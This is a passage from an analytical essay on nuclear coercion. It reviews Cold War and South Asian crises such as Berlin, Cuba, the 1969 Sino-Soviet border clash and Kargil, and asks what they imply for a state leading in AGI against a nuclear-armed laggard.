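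Within those limits, Schram finds that wars should be rarer in the nuclear era, and that under some conditions the wars that do happen should be shorter and more decisive. One of Schram's examples is Hungary in 1956, where the Soviet Union sent 30,000 troops to surround Budapest and crushed the revolution in eight days, although it knew the crisis might lead to a confrontation with the West. Khrushchev later told his son that perhaps the Americans had stayed out because everything happened so quickly. Schram admits that the example is only suggestive, since any government has reasons to end a revolt fast.

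In the model, war becomes rarer partly because challengers hold back and partly because defenders give in without fighting, so fewer wars need not mean that states keep what they have. Added nuclear danger helps the defender when both sides care a lot about the prize, and Schram counts West Berlin as one of these cases. If neither side cares much, the danger can make the defender unwilling to fight, and a challenger that sees this can take the prize.

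Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, question whether willingness to run risks is a good guide to who will run them. In one of their examples, a defender can choose a mild response with a 5 per cent risk of escalation or a strong one with a 20 per cent risk that would gain it more. If neither response takes any resources to carry out, the more resolved defender takes the bigger risk. But if the more resolved defender can also carry out the mild response with far fewer resources, it chooses that one, and the less resolved defender takes the bigger risk. They cite the Berlin airlift of 1948, when Western aircraft supplied the city through a Soviet blockade, as a crisis whose outcome depended more on capability than on resolve. A state that leads in AGI and has many easy ways to apply pressure might likewise take fewer nuclear risks than its rival, even if it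 cares just as much about the outcome.

### Thirteen attempts at conventional coercion

In *Threading the Needle* (2026), Tyler Bowen asks when the threat of conventional defeat will make a nuclear-armed state give in. He thinks the challenger needs both a limited conventional option and a strong second-strike capability.

A limited option restricts where the fighting takes place, what it hits, how many forces take part and how long it lasts. These limits reduce the risk of accidents and unauthorised launches. They also show the target that its government and territory are not at stake, which gives it less reason to widen the war. But the operation also has to work, because a target that expects to defeat it can stand firm instead of having to choose between conceding and escalating. The challenger's second-strike capability should make escalation look worse than conceding, because a target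 that used even one small nuclear weapon would risk a full nuclear exchange in which it could not protect itself.

If both the AGI leader and the laggard have secure arsenals, the leader always has the strong second strike, and the outcome depends on whether it can find a limited but decisive operation. An AGI lead might help a great deal, since more accurate weapons and better intelligence let a smaller force achieve more. The laggard could respond by spreading out its nuclear weapons and delegating authority to use them early in a crisis. The leader would then have to avoid more targets, which would make its operation less likely to succeed. Bowen expects suitable opportunities to be rare even for a strong state.

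To test the theory, Bowen collected crises between two nuclear powers in which one backed a demand with conventional threats. Bowen then kept the demands that relied at least partly on the prospect of a limited conventional success. There were thirteen:

| Crisis | Who pressed whom | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin, 1958–59 | Soviet Union, United States | Leave West Berlin |
| Berlin, 1961 | Soviet Union, United States | Leave West Berlin |
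| Cuba, 1962 | United States, Soviet Union | Remove missiles |
| Sino-Soviet border, 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Negotiate over the border |
| Cienfuegos, Cuba, 1970 | United States, Soviet Union | Remove a submarine base |
| Yom Kippur War, 1973 | Soviet Union, United States | Make Israel observe the ceasefire |
| Kargil, 1999 | Pakistan, India | Accept a new line in Kashmir |
| Kargil, 1999 | India, Pakistan | Withdraw behind the old line |
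| Operation Parakram, 2001–02 | India, Pakistan | Stop supporting militants |
| Operation Parakram, 2001–02 | Pakistan, India | End the military pressure |
| Korea, 2013 | United States, North Korea | Make nuclear concessions |
| Ukraine | Russia, United States | Stop helping Ukraine |
| Ukraine | United States, Russia | End the war and return territory |

Bowen counted a demand as successful if the target conceded the main point, and judged separately whether the challenger had a limited option and a strong second strike. Only five demands succeeded, including the American demand over Cuba and India's at Kargil. In all five, the challenger had both, as the theory requires.

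The fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the thirteen demands come from only ten crises and the outcome in Ukraine was still open when Bowen wrote. Even if the demands were a random sample, five successes in thirteen would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 20 to over 60 per cent. They are not a random sample, because governments tend to make demands when they think they have a good option. Such selection effects are among the standard difficulties discussed in Bell and Macdonald's *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019). A researcher who already knows who won also has some discretion in judging whether an option was "effective" or "limited". Changing the verdict on one or two crises would substantially weaken the pattern.

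Bowen looks closely at two pairs of crises because a pattern of outcomes can't show why each target gave in. The first pair is Kargil and Parakram, in which India succeeded and then failed against the same rival. The second is Berlin and Cuba.

### Berlin, 1958–61

In November 1958 and again in June 1961, Khrushchev gave the Western powers an ultimatum to leave West Berlin, which would become a "free city", and to recognise East Germany. He told colleagues that the balance of conventional forces might be arguable elsewhere, but that in Berlin the Soviet Union was stronger and the Americans would have to agree.

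American officials did not dispute the military part of this. A 1954 policy paper had concluded that if Soviet troops resisted an attempt to force a way into Berlin, the United States should resort to general war rather than send more units. As late as August 1962, Kennedy laughed and agreed when Llewellyn Thompson, the former ambassador to Moscow, told him that Khrushchev had always thought he had the Americans "over a barrel" in Berlin.

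So the United States relied on its nuclear weapons. Eisenhower wanted the Soviets to know from the start that "our whole stack is in play". Kennedy wrote to General Lucius Clay, his representative in West Berlin, that the country would have to use nuclear weapons if all else failed. In April 1961 Khrushchev did not believe any Western leader would start a nuclear war over a city of two and a half million people. "There are no such idiots or they have not yet been born," he told the columnist Walter Lippmann. On 25 July Kennedy publicly promised to stand by West Berlin. By 3 August Khrushchev was telling his allies that war was possible and that the Americans "can unleash it". He dropped the ultimatum and built the Berlin Wall.

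Bowen attributes the failure to the Soviet Union's weak second strike. It had only four operational launch sites for intercontinental missiles in 1961, so the United States could credibly threaten to escalate. If Bowen is right, Berlin offers little reassurance to a state that lags in AGI, because an AGI leader with a secure arsenal would not have this weakness.

Khrushchev's own words suggest a different explanation. The nuclear balance was much the same in August as in April, but his opinion of Kennedy had changed, and he seems to have abandoned the ultimatum once he decided that the Americans might really fight. This explanation is closer to a contest of resolve, in which the side willing to run the greater risk wins, and it would apply equally to a challenger with a secure arsenal. Both explanations could be partly true, since the weakness of the Soviet arsenal may have made American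 threats easier to believe.

Khrushchev also partly succeeded in Berlin. The Wall did not remove the Western garrison, but it stopped the flow of people leaving East Germany, which had become an urgent problem. He built it on his own side of the line, so the Western powers would have had to start the fighting to prevent it. A stronger state that fails to compel its rival may still be able to achieve the part of its aim that does not require the rival's consent.

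### Cuba, 1962

In Cuba, the United States made the demand. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade to stop further deliveries, and threatened an airstrike and invasion if the missiles stayed. One of the Soviet generals on the island recalled that their forces were outnumbered ten to one and could have repelled a large assault only with tactical nuclear weapons.

The American option was less limited than would best fit the theory. Bowen calls it "somewhat limited", because the fighting could have stayed around Cuba but would have begun with an attack on nuclear missiles. Kennedy expected the Soviet Union to respond by seizing Berlin, which would leave him only nuclear weapons, a choice he called "a hell of an alternative". He was wrong about Berlin. When a Soviet official suggested pressure there, Khrushchev told him to keep such advice to himself. But the Americans probably underestimated the nuclear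 danger around Cuba. Moscow had sent short-range nuclear rockets to the island and nuclear-armed submarines to the waters around it, and had at first authorised local commanders to use the weapons. Khrushchev withdrew some of that authority during the crisis, but he could not take away the commanders' physical ability to fire, and the crew of one submarine came close to using a nuclear torpedo. American pressure worked in October 1962 because both governments believed the United States could invade successfully, but an actual invasion might have led to nuclear use within days.

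There is good evidence that the threat of invasion influenced Khrushchev. On 26 October, after Soviet intelligence reported that an attack was imminent, he offered to remove the missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. When no attack came over the next day, he grew calmer and also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. On the evening of 27 October, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, warned the Soviet ambassador that preparations for an attack were moving fast. When Khrushchev's aides read out the ambassador's report, the mood in the room grew even more nervous, and he quickly accepted the American terms.

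The obvious rival explanation is American nuclear superiority. A Pentagon adviser calculated that even after an all-out Soviet attack, the United States would have at least 483 nuclear weapons left to fire back. Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), which compares 52 pairings of states in nuclear crises, finds that the side with the superior arsenal was more likely to win. Others, including Sechser and Fuhrmann in *Standoffs* (2017), doubt that nuclear weapons are much use for coercion at all.

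Bowen offers three arguments against American nuclear superiority as the cause. First, Khrushchev issued his Berlin ultimatums although the Soviet Union was far behind. Second, Kennedy took no encouragement from being ahead. When the head of the Air Force urged him to be bolder, he replied, "you're talking about the destruction of a country". Third, Khrushchev probably learned of the American nuclear alert around 25 October, and afterwards his willingness to settle rose and fell with the apparent chance of an invasion.

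The timing is the most persuasive of these, but it only shows that the threat of invasion mattered. The nuclear balance didn't change during the crisis, so it can't explain why Khrushchev changed his mind from one day to the next. It could still explain why an invasion frightened him so much, since he had no good way to escalate. The ultimatums show that nuclear inferiority did not stop Khrushchev from starting a crisis, but it may still have led him to back out of one.

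Comparing the two crises doesn't settle the matter either. The United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons and won both times. Bowen's theory predicts both results, because the Soviet Union had a weak second strike when it made its demand over Berlin, and the United States had a strong one when it made its demand over Cuba. The theory of the nuclear revolution also predicts them, because it expects the defender of the status quo to prevail. The West was defending its existing position in Berlin, and the United States was trying to restore the status quo in Cuba by getting newly placed Soviet missiles removed.

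Neither Berlin nor Cuba is a case of a stronger state successfully pressing a rival whose retaliation was assured, so neither is a direct precedent for an AGI leader facing a laggard with a secure arsenal. Cuba comes closest, judging by Kennedy's behaviour rather than the number of warheads, because he acted as though even a small Soviet retaliation would be unacceptable.

The other rival explanation is that Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for concessions. The United States publicly promised not to invade Cuba, and Robert Kennedy privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would be gone within a few months. Unlike the promise about the Jupiters, the promise not to invade was valuable only because an invasion seemed likely, so it was more a part of the threat than an alternative to it. Thompson understood this at the time and argued that the important thing for Khrushchev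 was being able to say he had saved Cuba.

Removing the Jupiter missiles from Turkey was a real concession, though a small one, because Kennedy already wanted them out. By 27 October he was prepared to accept the exchange publicly if nothing else worked, against the wishes of many of his advisers. He could probably have got the Soviet missiles out of Cuba on those terms without any further threat. The final warning produced a quicker settlement in which the American half of the trade stayed secret, sparing Washington a quarrel with its allies. The earlier pressure achieved more, since Khrushchev had offered nothing until he thought an invasion was coming.

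The United States thus had overwhelming local forces and a far larger nuclear arsenal, and it still made two concessions. Its demand was also modest, because removing the missiles put the Soviet Union back where it had been a few months earlier, with its ally still in power. An AGI leader would be demanding much more if it wanted a laggard to give up something the laggard had held for decades.

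## Cold War proxy wars and the Sino-Soviet border clash of 1969

Soviet and American pilots fought each other for more than two years in the Korean War, when the Soviet Union had few nuclear weapons and no reliable way to deliver them to American cities. The two countries' forces did not fight in the later crisis over Berlin, and in the Cuban missile crisis Soviet fire killed only one American, the pilot of a spy plane. Snyder's paradox would lead us to expect more direct fighting between the superpowers once both had secure arsenals, but there was less.

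### Soviet pilots over Korea

Soviet pilots flew MiG-15 jet fighters against American aircraft from November 1950 until the armistice of July 1953. Stalin tried to hide their involvement. The aircraft carried Chinese or North Korean markings, and the pilots had orders to speak Chinese or Korean on the radio, though they tended to forget this in dogfights. They were also ordered to stay away from the front and the sea, where the enemy might capture them if they bailed out.

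American intelligence worked out that Soviet pilots were flying, but Washington kept quiet too, because the news might have led Congress and the public to demand retaliation against the Soviet Union. Soviet records list 335 aircraft and about 120 pilots lost. Each side claimed to have shot down far more aircraft than the other admitted losing.

In 1950 the United States had about 300 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union perhaps five. The Korean War shows that two governments can keep direct fighting limited without a stable nuclear balance, if both want to and neither has to admit to the fighting. This doesn't refute the paradox, which leaves room for limited war without secure arsenals. Cyber attacks offer similar deniability, so an AGI leader and a laggard might do each other a good deal of damage before either felt forced to respond openly.

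### Angola, Ethiopia and Afghanistan

By 1969 the Soviet Union had roughly as many long-range missiles and bombers as the United States. Over the next decade it intervened further from home than before. In 1975 and 1976 it armed, and later helped transport, the Cuban troops, eventually about 36,000, who secured power for the Marxist MPLA in Angola. In 1977 and 1978 it sent Ethiopia about a billion dollars' worth of arms, and Soviet generals helped direct the Ethiopian and Cuban counter-offensive that drove out a Somali invasion. In December 1979 the Soviet army itself entered Afghanistan, killed the communist president, Hafizullah Amin, and installed another.

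American critics of détente, including the former Pentagon official Paul Nitze, blamed the nuclear balance. They argued that once Moscow had caught up, it no longer feared that Washington would escalate. Soviet leaders sometimes talked as though parity had raised their standing. Foreign minister Andrei Gromyko told the party congress in 1971 that nobody could now settle an important international question without the Soviet Union.

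The timing fits this explanation, but not much else does. Each intervention followed a local upheaval that Moscow had not planned. Portugal's revolution of 1974 ended its rule in Angola and left three movements fighting over the country. After South Africa invaded, Castro sent combat troops in November 1975 without asking Moscow first. Somalia was a Soviet client when it attacked Ethiopia, whose revolution had just turned it towards Moscow. The Soviet leadership had ideological reasons to help, and it feared losing revolutionary movements to China, which backed the MPLA's rivals. The Soviet Union also now had the long-range transport aircraft and navy it had lacked in 1960, when its attempt to support Patrice Lumumba's government in the Congo failed.

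In March 1979 the Politburo turned down an Afghan request for troops, partly because an invasion would damage détente. It changed its mind in December, although the nuclear balance was the same. By then the Afghan leader, Hafizullah Amin, had ordered his predecessor's killing, Moscow suspected him of turning to the Americans, and there was little détente left to protect. Parity may still have made the Politburo more comfortable with the decision, but Khrushchev had taken much bigger risks over Berlin and Cuba when the Soviet Union was far behind in nuclear weapons.

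Moscow intervened in places the United States would not fight for, and this is more informative than the dates of the interventions. The United States had no troops in Angola, Ethiopia or Afghanistan, and Congress had cut off covert aid to the MPLA's opponents in Angola. In the Horn of Africa, Moscow assured Washington that the Ethiopians would stop at the Somali border, and they did. After the invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter declared that the United States would defend the Persian Gulf by force, and no Soviet army went there. An AGI leader could probably intervene in such places more often and with fewer resources. It might still fail after intervening, as the Soviet army did in Afghanistan after nine years of war against Afghan fighters with Western weapons.

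### The fighting on Zhenbao

China and the Soviet Union sent regular troops against each other in 1969. In *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, Gerson (2010) called this one of only two direct conventional conflicts between nuclear-armed states by the time of writing, the other being Kargil. That count excludes the secret air war over Korea.

Zhenbao, which Russians call Damansky, is a small uninhabited island in the Ussuri River and is often under water. An 1860 treaty made the river part of the border. China held that the border followed the main channel, which put Zhenbao on its side, while Moscow held that it ran along the Chinese bank. In 1964 Soviet negotiators accepted the main channel, which would have given China about 400 islands, including Zhenbao. Moscow would not sign until the two sides also settled a dispute over islands near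 Khabarovsk. The talks collapsed after Mao told Japanese visitors that China had not yet presented its account for Vladivostok and other Soviet territory in the Far East.

The Soviet Union increased its forces near the border from 14 divisions in 1965 to between 27 and 34 in 1969, with 270,000 to 290,000 men. About half the divisions were ready for combat. China had about 59 divisions, but they were lightly armed and had no motor transport. The nuclear gap was much wider. China had tested its first bomb only in 1964, and the CIA credited it with fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, all vulnerable to a first strike. Later estimates give China a few dozen warheads, more than it could have delivered.

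On the night of 1 March 1969, about 300 Chinese soldiers crept onto Zhenbao Island and dug in. The next morning, another 20 to 30 marched across the ice in plain view, shouting slogans. Soviet border guards came out to send them away, as they had many times before. The first row of Chinese then scattered, and the second row opened fire. The fighting killed 31 Soviet guards and wounded 14, while Chinese losses are still unknown.

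Each government accused the other of starting the clash. But for *Return to Zhenbao Island* (2001), Lyle Goldstein interviewed 11 Russian and 7 Chinese specialists and found broad agreement that China had planned an ambush. One of the Chinese specialists, the historian Li Danhui, said that Chinese troops had tried at least twice before to provoke such a clash, but that Soviet troops had retreated.

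Mao's motive is less certain. Gerson thinks he meant to deter Moscow, whose troop build-up and 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia had alarmed him. Lyle Goldstein doubts that Czechoslovakia mattered much, because the Soviet Union had been intervening in Eastern Europe for years and Mao had welcomed its intervention in Hungary.

If the ambush was meant to deter Moscow, it failed, because Moscow took it as a sign that China had become aggressive and unpredictable. A much larger battle followed on 15 March. Robinson's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* (1972) blames China for the first clash and the Soviet Union for the second, as most later scholars do. In nine hours the Soviet side used at least 50 tanks and armoured carriers, flew 36 air sorties and fired about 10,000 artillery rounds against some 2,000 Chinese. It also used its Grad rocket launcher for the first time. The Soviets still failed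 to dislodge the Chinese from the island and lost one of their secret T-62 tanks, now in a Beijing museum.

Historians disagree about which side lost more men. Robinson put the casualties of 15 March at 60 Soviet and 800 Chinese in one later publication, and at 140 Soviet and 39 Chinese in another. Another count, covering both battles, is at least 91 Soviet and 30 Chinese dead.

Gerson finds little sign that China's small nuclear arsenal emboldened Mao to attack or that the huge Soviet one made him more cautious. The stability–instability paradox therefore doesn't explain the ambush. China, the weaker state, attacked because the Soviet build-up frightened it, and the Soviet Union mistook the warning for aggression. An AGI leader that rapidly expanded its forces near a laggard could provoke the same kind of attack and misread it in the same way.

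### Soviet threats and China's alert

Moscow now both offered talks and made threats. When Premier Alexei Kosygin telephoned Mao on 21 March, the Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. Beijing answered a written proposal in April by advising Moscow to "calm down a little". Soviet radio meanwhile told Chinese listeners that Soviet nuclear rockets had practically unlimited range and that China had no such rockets.

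Soviet rocket forces in the Far East went on alert for several days after the second battle. Perkovich (2026) uses this alert to show that such signals are ambiguous, since a government may raise an alert to prepare for a launch, warn its rival, or protect its own missiles. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, thought the Soviet pressure that spring was "an empty show of strength". In June Soviet bombers moved to Siberia and Mongolia and practised attacks on Chinese nuclear sites, but Beijing still did not agree to border talks on terms Moscow could accept.

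Its attitude changed in August. On 13 August, Soviet troops with tanks and two helicopters ambushed and killed 38 Chinese soldiers at Tielieketi in Xinjiang. Five days later, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Moscow had put similar questions to several foreign communist parties. On 27 August, the CIA director, Richard Helms, told reporters about some of these approaches, but not the one in Washington.

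Gerson considers Helms's disclosure the turning point. Radio threats might be propaganda, but Moscow seemed to be planning something if it was asking other governments how they would react. Within about a day, Beijing ordered its border provinces to mobilise and its cities to dig air-raid shelters. Mao agreed to a meeting on 10 September, and Kosygin flew in to see Zhou at Beijing airport the next day.

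Zhou told Kosygin that Moscow must know how limited China's nuclear forces were, but that if it destroyed them, China would consider itself at war and fight "to the bitter end". China was relying on its huge army and population to deter a nuclear strike, whereas states usually rely on nuclear weapons to deter a conventional attack. The threat apparently worried Soviet leaders. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, recalled that the Politburo was terrified of an invasion by millions of Chinese. The Trans-Siberian Railway was also vulnerable because it ran close to the border.

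Shevchenko also said that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to use multi-megaton weapons to remove the Chinese threat for good, while another senior officer, Nikolai Ogarkov, warned that this would mean world war. Gerson finds no evidence that Moscow seriously contemplated a nuclear strike, although it may have considered a conventional one more seriously. American analysts noted at the time that Moscow could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon. China's arsenal therefore had some value as a deterrent, even though Mao had said in 1968 that China could not be counted as a nuclear country.

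Chinese leaders remained alarmed after agreeing to talks because they noticed that Kosygin had never ruled out a nuclear attack. On 16 September Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with KGB connections, wrote in a London newspaper that Soviet nuclear forces were aimed at China's nuclear facilities. The Chinese leaders expected an attack on 1 October, China's national day. When none came, they suspected that the plane bringing the Soviet negotiators might be carrying nuclear weapons. Mao left for Wuhan, and most of the leadership scattered. On 18 October, without first asking Mao, the defence minister, Lin Biao, ordered the missile forces to prepare for launch. It is the only time China is known to have put its nuclear forces on full alert, and the order included a type of missile not yet in service.

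Moscow had wanted to frighten China into talking, but the fear also led China to ready weapons that a first strike could destroy. If Soviet intelligence had seen the preparations, Moscow might have concluded that it had to attack first. But the Soviet plane landed without incident, and the talks began on 20 October.

### What the Soviet Union gained

Moscow got the talks it had sought since March and a quieter border. Gerson calls this a rare success for nuclear compellence. But *Threading the Needle* lists three forms of Soviet pressure in 1969, more than in any of Bowen's other cases: the prospect of a limited conventional victory, the risk of nuclear war, and a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces. Tielieketi and the Helms disclosure came only two weeks apart, so it is hard to say which of them persuaded Beijing to negotiate.

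The value of Moscow's nuclear superiority is also disputed. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that advocates of superiority are wrong to cite 1969, among other cases, because the leaders responsible for nuclear decisions did not experience superiority as leverage.

Downes and Glaser's *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026) offers a way to reconcile some of the disagreement. States that expect nuclear threats can avoid a crisis, so those that enter one tend to be well matched, and nuclear superiority predicts little about the outcome. When a threat is a surprise, the target has not accounted for the nuclear balance, which can then affect the outcome. China seems to fit the second case, if Gerson is right that Mao gave the balance little thought before attacking.

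Moscow had demanded very little, and Beijing gave up no territory by agreeing to talk. A Hoover Institution essay concludes that neither side gained anything meaningful from the conflict. China kept de facto control of Zhenbao. In 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev publicly accepted that the border should follow the main channel, and the border agreement of May 1991 assigned the island to China. The Soviet Union thus conceded what its negotiators had been ready to give in 1964. The two countries did not agree to divide the islands near Khabarovsk until 2004.

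The confrontation was also expensive for Moscow. Lyle Goldstein cites an estimate that the Far East came to absorb at least a third of Soviet military assets. Moscow also spent much of 1974 to 1990 building a second railway across eastern Siberia, 3,843 kilometres long, because the Trans-Siberian was nearly impossible to defend. The war scare gave Beijing a reason to improve relations with Washington, and Nixon visited China in 1972. A laggard that fears an AGI leader may likewise look for a powerful partner, and the leader could lose more as a result than it won in the original dispute.

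It is doubtful at best that China could have retaliated after a Soviet nuclear strike, so the 1969 crisis does not show what a stronger state can get from a rival whose retaliation is assured. Moscow's success in forcing talks may not be repeatable, because its most frightening threat was to destroy China's nuclear sites, and an AGI leader could not credibly threaten to do that to a secure arsenal. Moscow's meagre gains are better evidence for the AGI case, since a laggard with a secure arsenal should be harder to coerce than a country with fewer than ten missiles. But China's main protection was its ability to fight a long ground war, which an AGI leader with large automated forces might fear less than Moscow did. Moscow also never tried for much more than talks, so nobody knows what Beijing might have conceded in October 1969, when its leaders had fled the capital.

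## India and Pakistan, 1999–2002: Kargil and the mobilisation that followed

Like China on Zhenbao in 1969, Pakistan was the weaker side when it sent soldiers onto Indian-held ground in early 1999. India had roughly twice as many active troops and combat aircraft, and an economy about seven times as large. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Pakistan's attack and India's restricted response are not what Snyder's argument would predict. If the two countries' nuclear weapons had cancelled each other out, as it supposes, India's stronger army should have had more freedom to act.

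### The heights above Kargil

India and Pakistan have disputed Kashmir since 1947, and a ceasefire line, now called the Line of Control, separates the parts they hold. In February 1999 their prime ministers, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, met in Lahore and promised to prevent nuclear and conventional conflict. Around that time, troops of Pakistan's Northern Light Infantry were crossing the line near Kargil and occupying empty posts on the Indian side. By May they held a strip 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a 150-kilometre front. From heights of 14,000 to 16,000 feet, they overlooked the road that supplies Indian troops in Ladakh and on the Siachen Glacier, which India had occupied in 1984.

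Pakistan claimed that the intruders were Kashmiri militants. Its plan is still unclear, but *Threading the Needle* suggests that it expected India to fail to retake the posts and hesitate to widen the war. Other governments would then have to stop the fighting while Pakistan still held the ground.

At first the Indian government allowed only infantry attacks, because the foreign minister, Jaswant Singh, feared that air strikes would escalate the conflict. By 25 May the first assault on Tololing, a ridge that became the main battlefield, had just failed, and the army had pleaded for help. That day Vajpayee let the air force join in but forbade it to cross the Line of Control. General V. P. Malik, the army chief, later called this period "the closest we came to enlarging the conflict area".

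Because India stayed on its own side of the line, its troops had to attack uphill under artillery and machine-gun fire. India increased its force from fewer than 10 infantry battalions in May to more than 50 by late July, and moved warships into position to threaten a blockade of Karachi. Its troops retook two important heights, Tololing by 20 June and Tiger Hill early on 4 July. Sharif was in Washington that day to ask President Clinton for help in ending the war. According to Bruce Riedel, a White House official at the time, Sharif had to choose between withdrawing and fighting a wider war without American sympathy. Pakistan announced its withdrawal the same day, and India declared the area clear on 26 July.

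More than 1,000 soldiers died, hundreds of them Pakistani. Pakistan was isolated diplomatically, and the quarrel between its government and its army contributed to a military coup that October.

Each country had an estimated eight nuclear warheads in 1999, a small arsenal by Cold War standards. Pakistan could not have destroyed every Indian airfield with eight weapons, and it had no satellite to track India's mobile missiles. Indian leaders worried about a Pakistani nuclear response, so they evidently did not expect to disarm Pakistan with a first strike either.

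### Operation Parakram

On 13 December 2001, gunmen attacked the Indian parliament. India blamed Pakistan and two militant groups based there, Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed. It demanded that Pakistan hand over twenty wanted men, close the militants' training camps, stop them crossing into Kashmir and renounce terrorism. To back these demands, India launched Operation Parakram, the largest mobilisation in its history. Estimates of the number of troops range from 500,000 to nearly 800,000. The higher figure comes from Yusuf and Zeb (2026), whose account in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* concentrates on Pakistan's side of the crisis.

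In January India planned limited thrusts across the Line of Control and a commando raid, but called both off. President Pervez Musharraf banned the two groups on 12 January and promised that nobody would use Pakistani territory for terrorism in Kashmir. On 14 May militants killed more than thirty people, mostly soldiers' relatives, at an army camp at Kaluchak in Jammu. India then planned to attack from Rajasthan, further south, using its three armoured strike corps to inflict a massive defeat on the Pakistani army. Pakistan tested three types of nuclear-capable missile within four days.

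In June the American diplomat Richard Armitage obtained Musharraf's promise to close the camps and end infiltration. Infiltration fell, then rose again. India began to withdraw its forces in October without having attacked, and Pakistan never handed over the twenty men. The Indian government counted 4,038 militant incidents in Jammu and Kashmir in 2002, only 11 per cent fewer than the year before.

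During the crisis, General Khalid Kidwai, who ran Pakistan's nuclear forces, publicly described the country's nuclear threshold for the first time. He said Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India took a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its army or air force, strangled it economically, or pushed it into political turmoil. When an Indian minister suggested cutting off Pakistan's river water, Pakistani officials reminded India of the economic condition.

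Yusuf and Zeb think Kidwai was partly trying to reassure foreigners, because all four conditions are extreme. They find no public evidence that Pakistan took any of the steps needed before using a nuclear weapon. The last two conditions still matter for an AGI leader, because they cover the economic and political pressure that is supposed to get around a nuclear deterrent. A government can easily declare such thresholds without being willing to act on them, but the leader would still have to guess how much economic damage the laggard would tolerate.

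### Why the same advantage worked only once

Bowen attributes the difference to India's options. At Kargil India could win without crossing the Line of Control, but in 2002 every useful operation meant crossing it, and India was badly equipped for the smaller ones. Raja Menon, a retired admiral, wrote that the three services together could not find one helicopter able to fly low over rough country on a dark night. That made commando raids on the camps impractical.

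A larger attack would have been slow. India kept its strike corps in the middle of the country, while Pakistan's troops were stationed close to the border and in position before India had finished mobilising. They also had a line of canals, bunkers and minefields some 2,000 kilometres long. Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, cites an estimate that India would have about 25 divisions against Pakistan's 21 after three weeks, and 28 against 21 after six. India could expect a decisive victory only over several months, by destroying much of Pakistan's army and seizing important territory. Those were two of Kidwai's conditions for using nuclear weapons, so India did not dare to fight the kind of war in which its superiority mattered most.

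The two crises also differed in what India wanted. In 1999 it wanted its posts back, and it was already taking them by force when Sharif agreed to withdraw. In 2002 it wanted the Pakistani government to arrest people and close camps inside Pakistan. Capturing territory would not have achieved this, and Pakistan could quietly break any promise once the Indian army had gone home.

American interests had changed as well. In 1999 Washington pressed Pakistan to withdraw. By 2002 it relied on Pakistani air bases and supply routes for its war in Afghanistan, so it urged India to show restraint and asked Musharraf to act against the militants. *Threading the Needle* treats the two crises as closely comparable because Kashmir mattered greatly to both countries and the nuclear balance was the same in both. The comparison is good evidence that nuclear superiority does not explain India's success at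 Kargil, but weaker evidence that India's military options made the difference, because the demands and the American position also changed.

India's lack of options is worrying for a state that is behind in AGI, because an AGI lead could supply what India was short of: precise weapons, night-flying aircraft and troops that could move before Pakistan was ready. With these, India might have raided the militants' camps in January 2002, though even successful raids might not have persuaded Pakistan's army to give up the militants for good.

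### Kapur's challenge

Most scholars used the stability–instability paradox to explain the fighting in South Asia. The political scientist Šumit Ganguly wrote that Kargil "conformed closely" to it. Kapur argues that this explanation gets the cause backwards. He defines strategic stability as a low probability that a conventional war will turn nuclear, and asks which side would benefit from it.

In Cold War Europe the potential attacker seemed to have the stronger conventional forces, so a low risk of nuclear escalation would have helped it. In South Asia the weaker state, Pakistan, wants to change the border, while India would accept the Line of Control as permanent. If both governments were sure that a war would stay conventional, India could answer any raid with a full invasion, and Pakistan would have good reason not to attempt one. So Pakistan's boldness must depend on a real danger of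 nuclear escalation.

Kapur's argument holds only if a small Pakistani raid is fairly safe and a full-scale Indian reply is dangerous. If a raid on a few mountain posts were likely to start a nuclear war at once, Pakistan would not dare to make it. After a raid, India has to decide whether to take the step that might lead to disaster. The danger also draws in foreign governments that might otherwise ignore Kashmir, and Pakistan could hope that their involvement would bring a better settlement than it could win alone.

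Kapur calls this an instability–instability paradox and supports it with interviews from 2004. Benazir Bhutto, who was prime minister when Pakistan began backing the Kashmir insurgency in 1989, said Pakistan's senior officers were convinced that India could not answer with conventional war "because we had nuclear deterrence". Jalil Jilani, a senior official in Pakistan's foreign ministry, said that a conventional conflict could always get out of hand, and that this risk had deterred India and given other countries a stake in peace.

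Kapur found that Indian leaders became more confident after Kargil that a limited war would not turn nuclear. General Malik told him, "Kargil showed the way." If Pakistan could fight a limited war without causing a nuclear one, India could too. This confidence made India more willing to threaten an attack, as it did in 2002. Belief in strategic stability therefore emboldened India, the stronger state, as Snyder would have expected, but India was defending the existing border.

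The interviews fit Kapur's account well, though the interviewees were explaining decisions years afterwards and Bhutto was not in office during Kargil. The evidence for the part about foreign governments is more mixed. They intervened in 1999, but mainly to make Pakistan leave. The tactic worked better in 2002, when American pressure helped to hold India back. Yusuf and Zeb describe the United States as the most important audience for Pakistan's messages.

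Kapur also compared how often the two countries had military disputes before and after they acquired nuclear weapons. The figures come from his book *Dangerous Deterrent* (2007), as reproduced in Waris's *Nuclear Deterrence Failure in South Asia* (2017):

| Period | Nuclear status | Months with a dispute | Total months | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–89 | No nuclear weapons | 30 | 216 | 14% |
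| 1990–98 | Able to assemble them quickly | 73 | 101 | 72% |
| 1998–2002 | Openly nuclear-armed | 45 | 55 | 82% |

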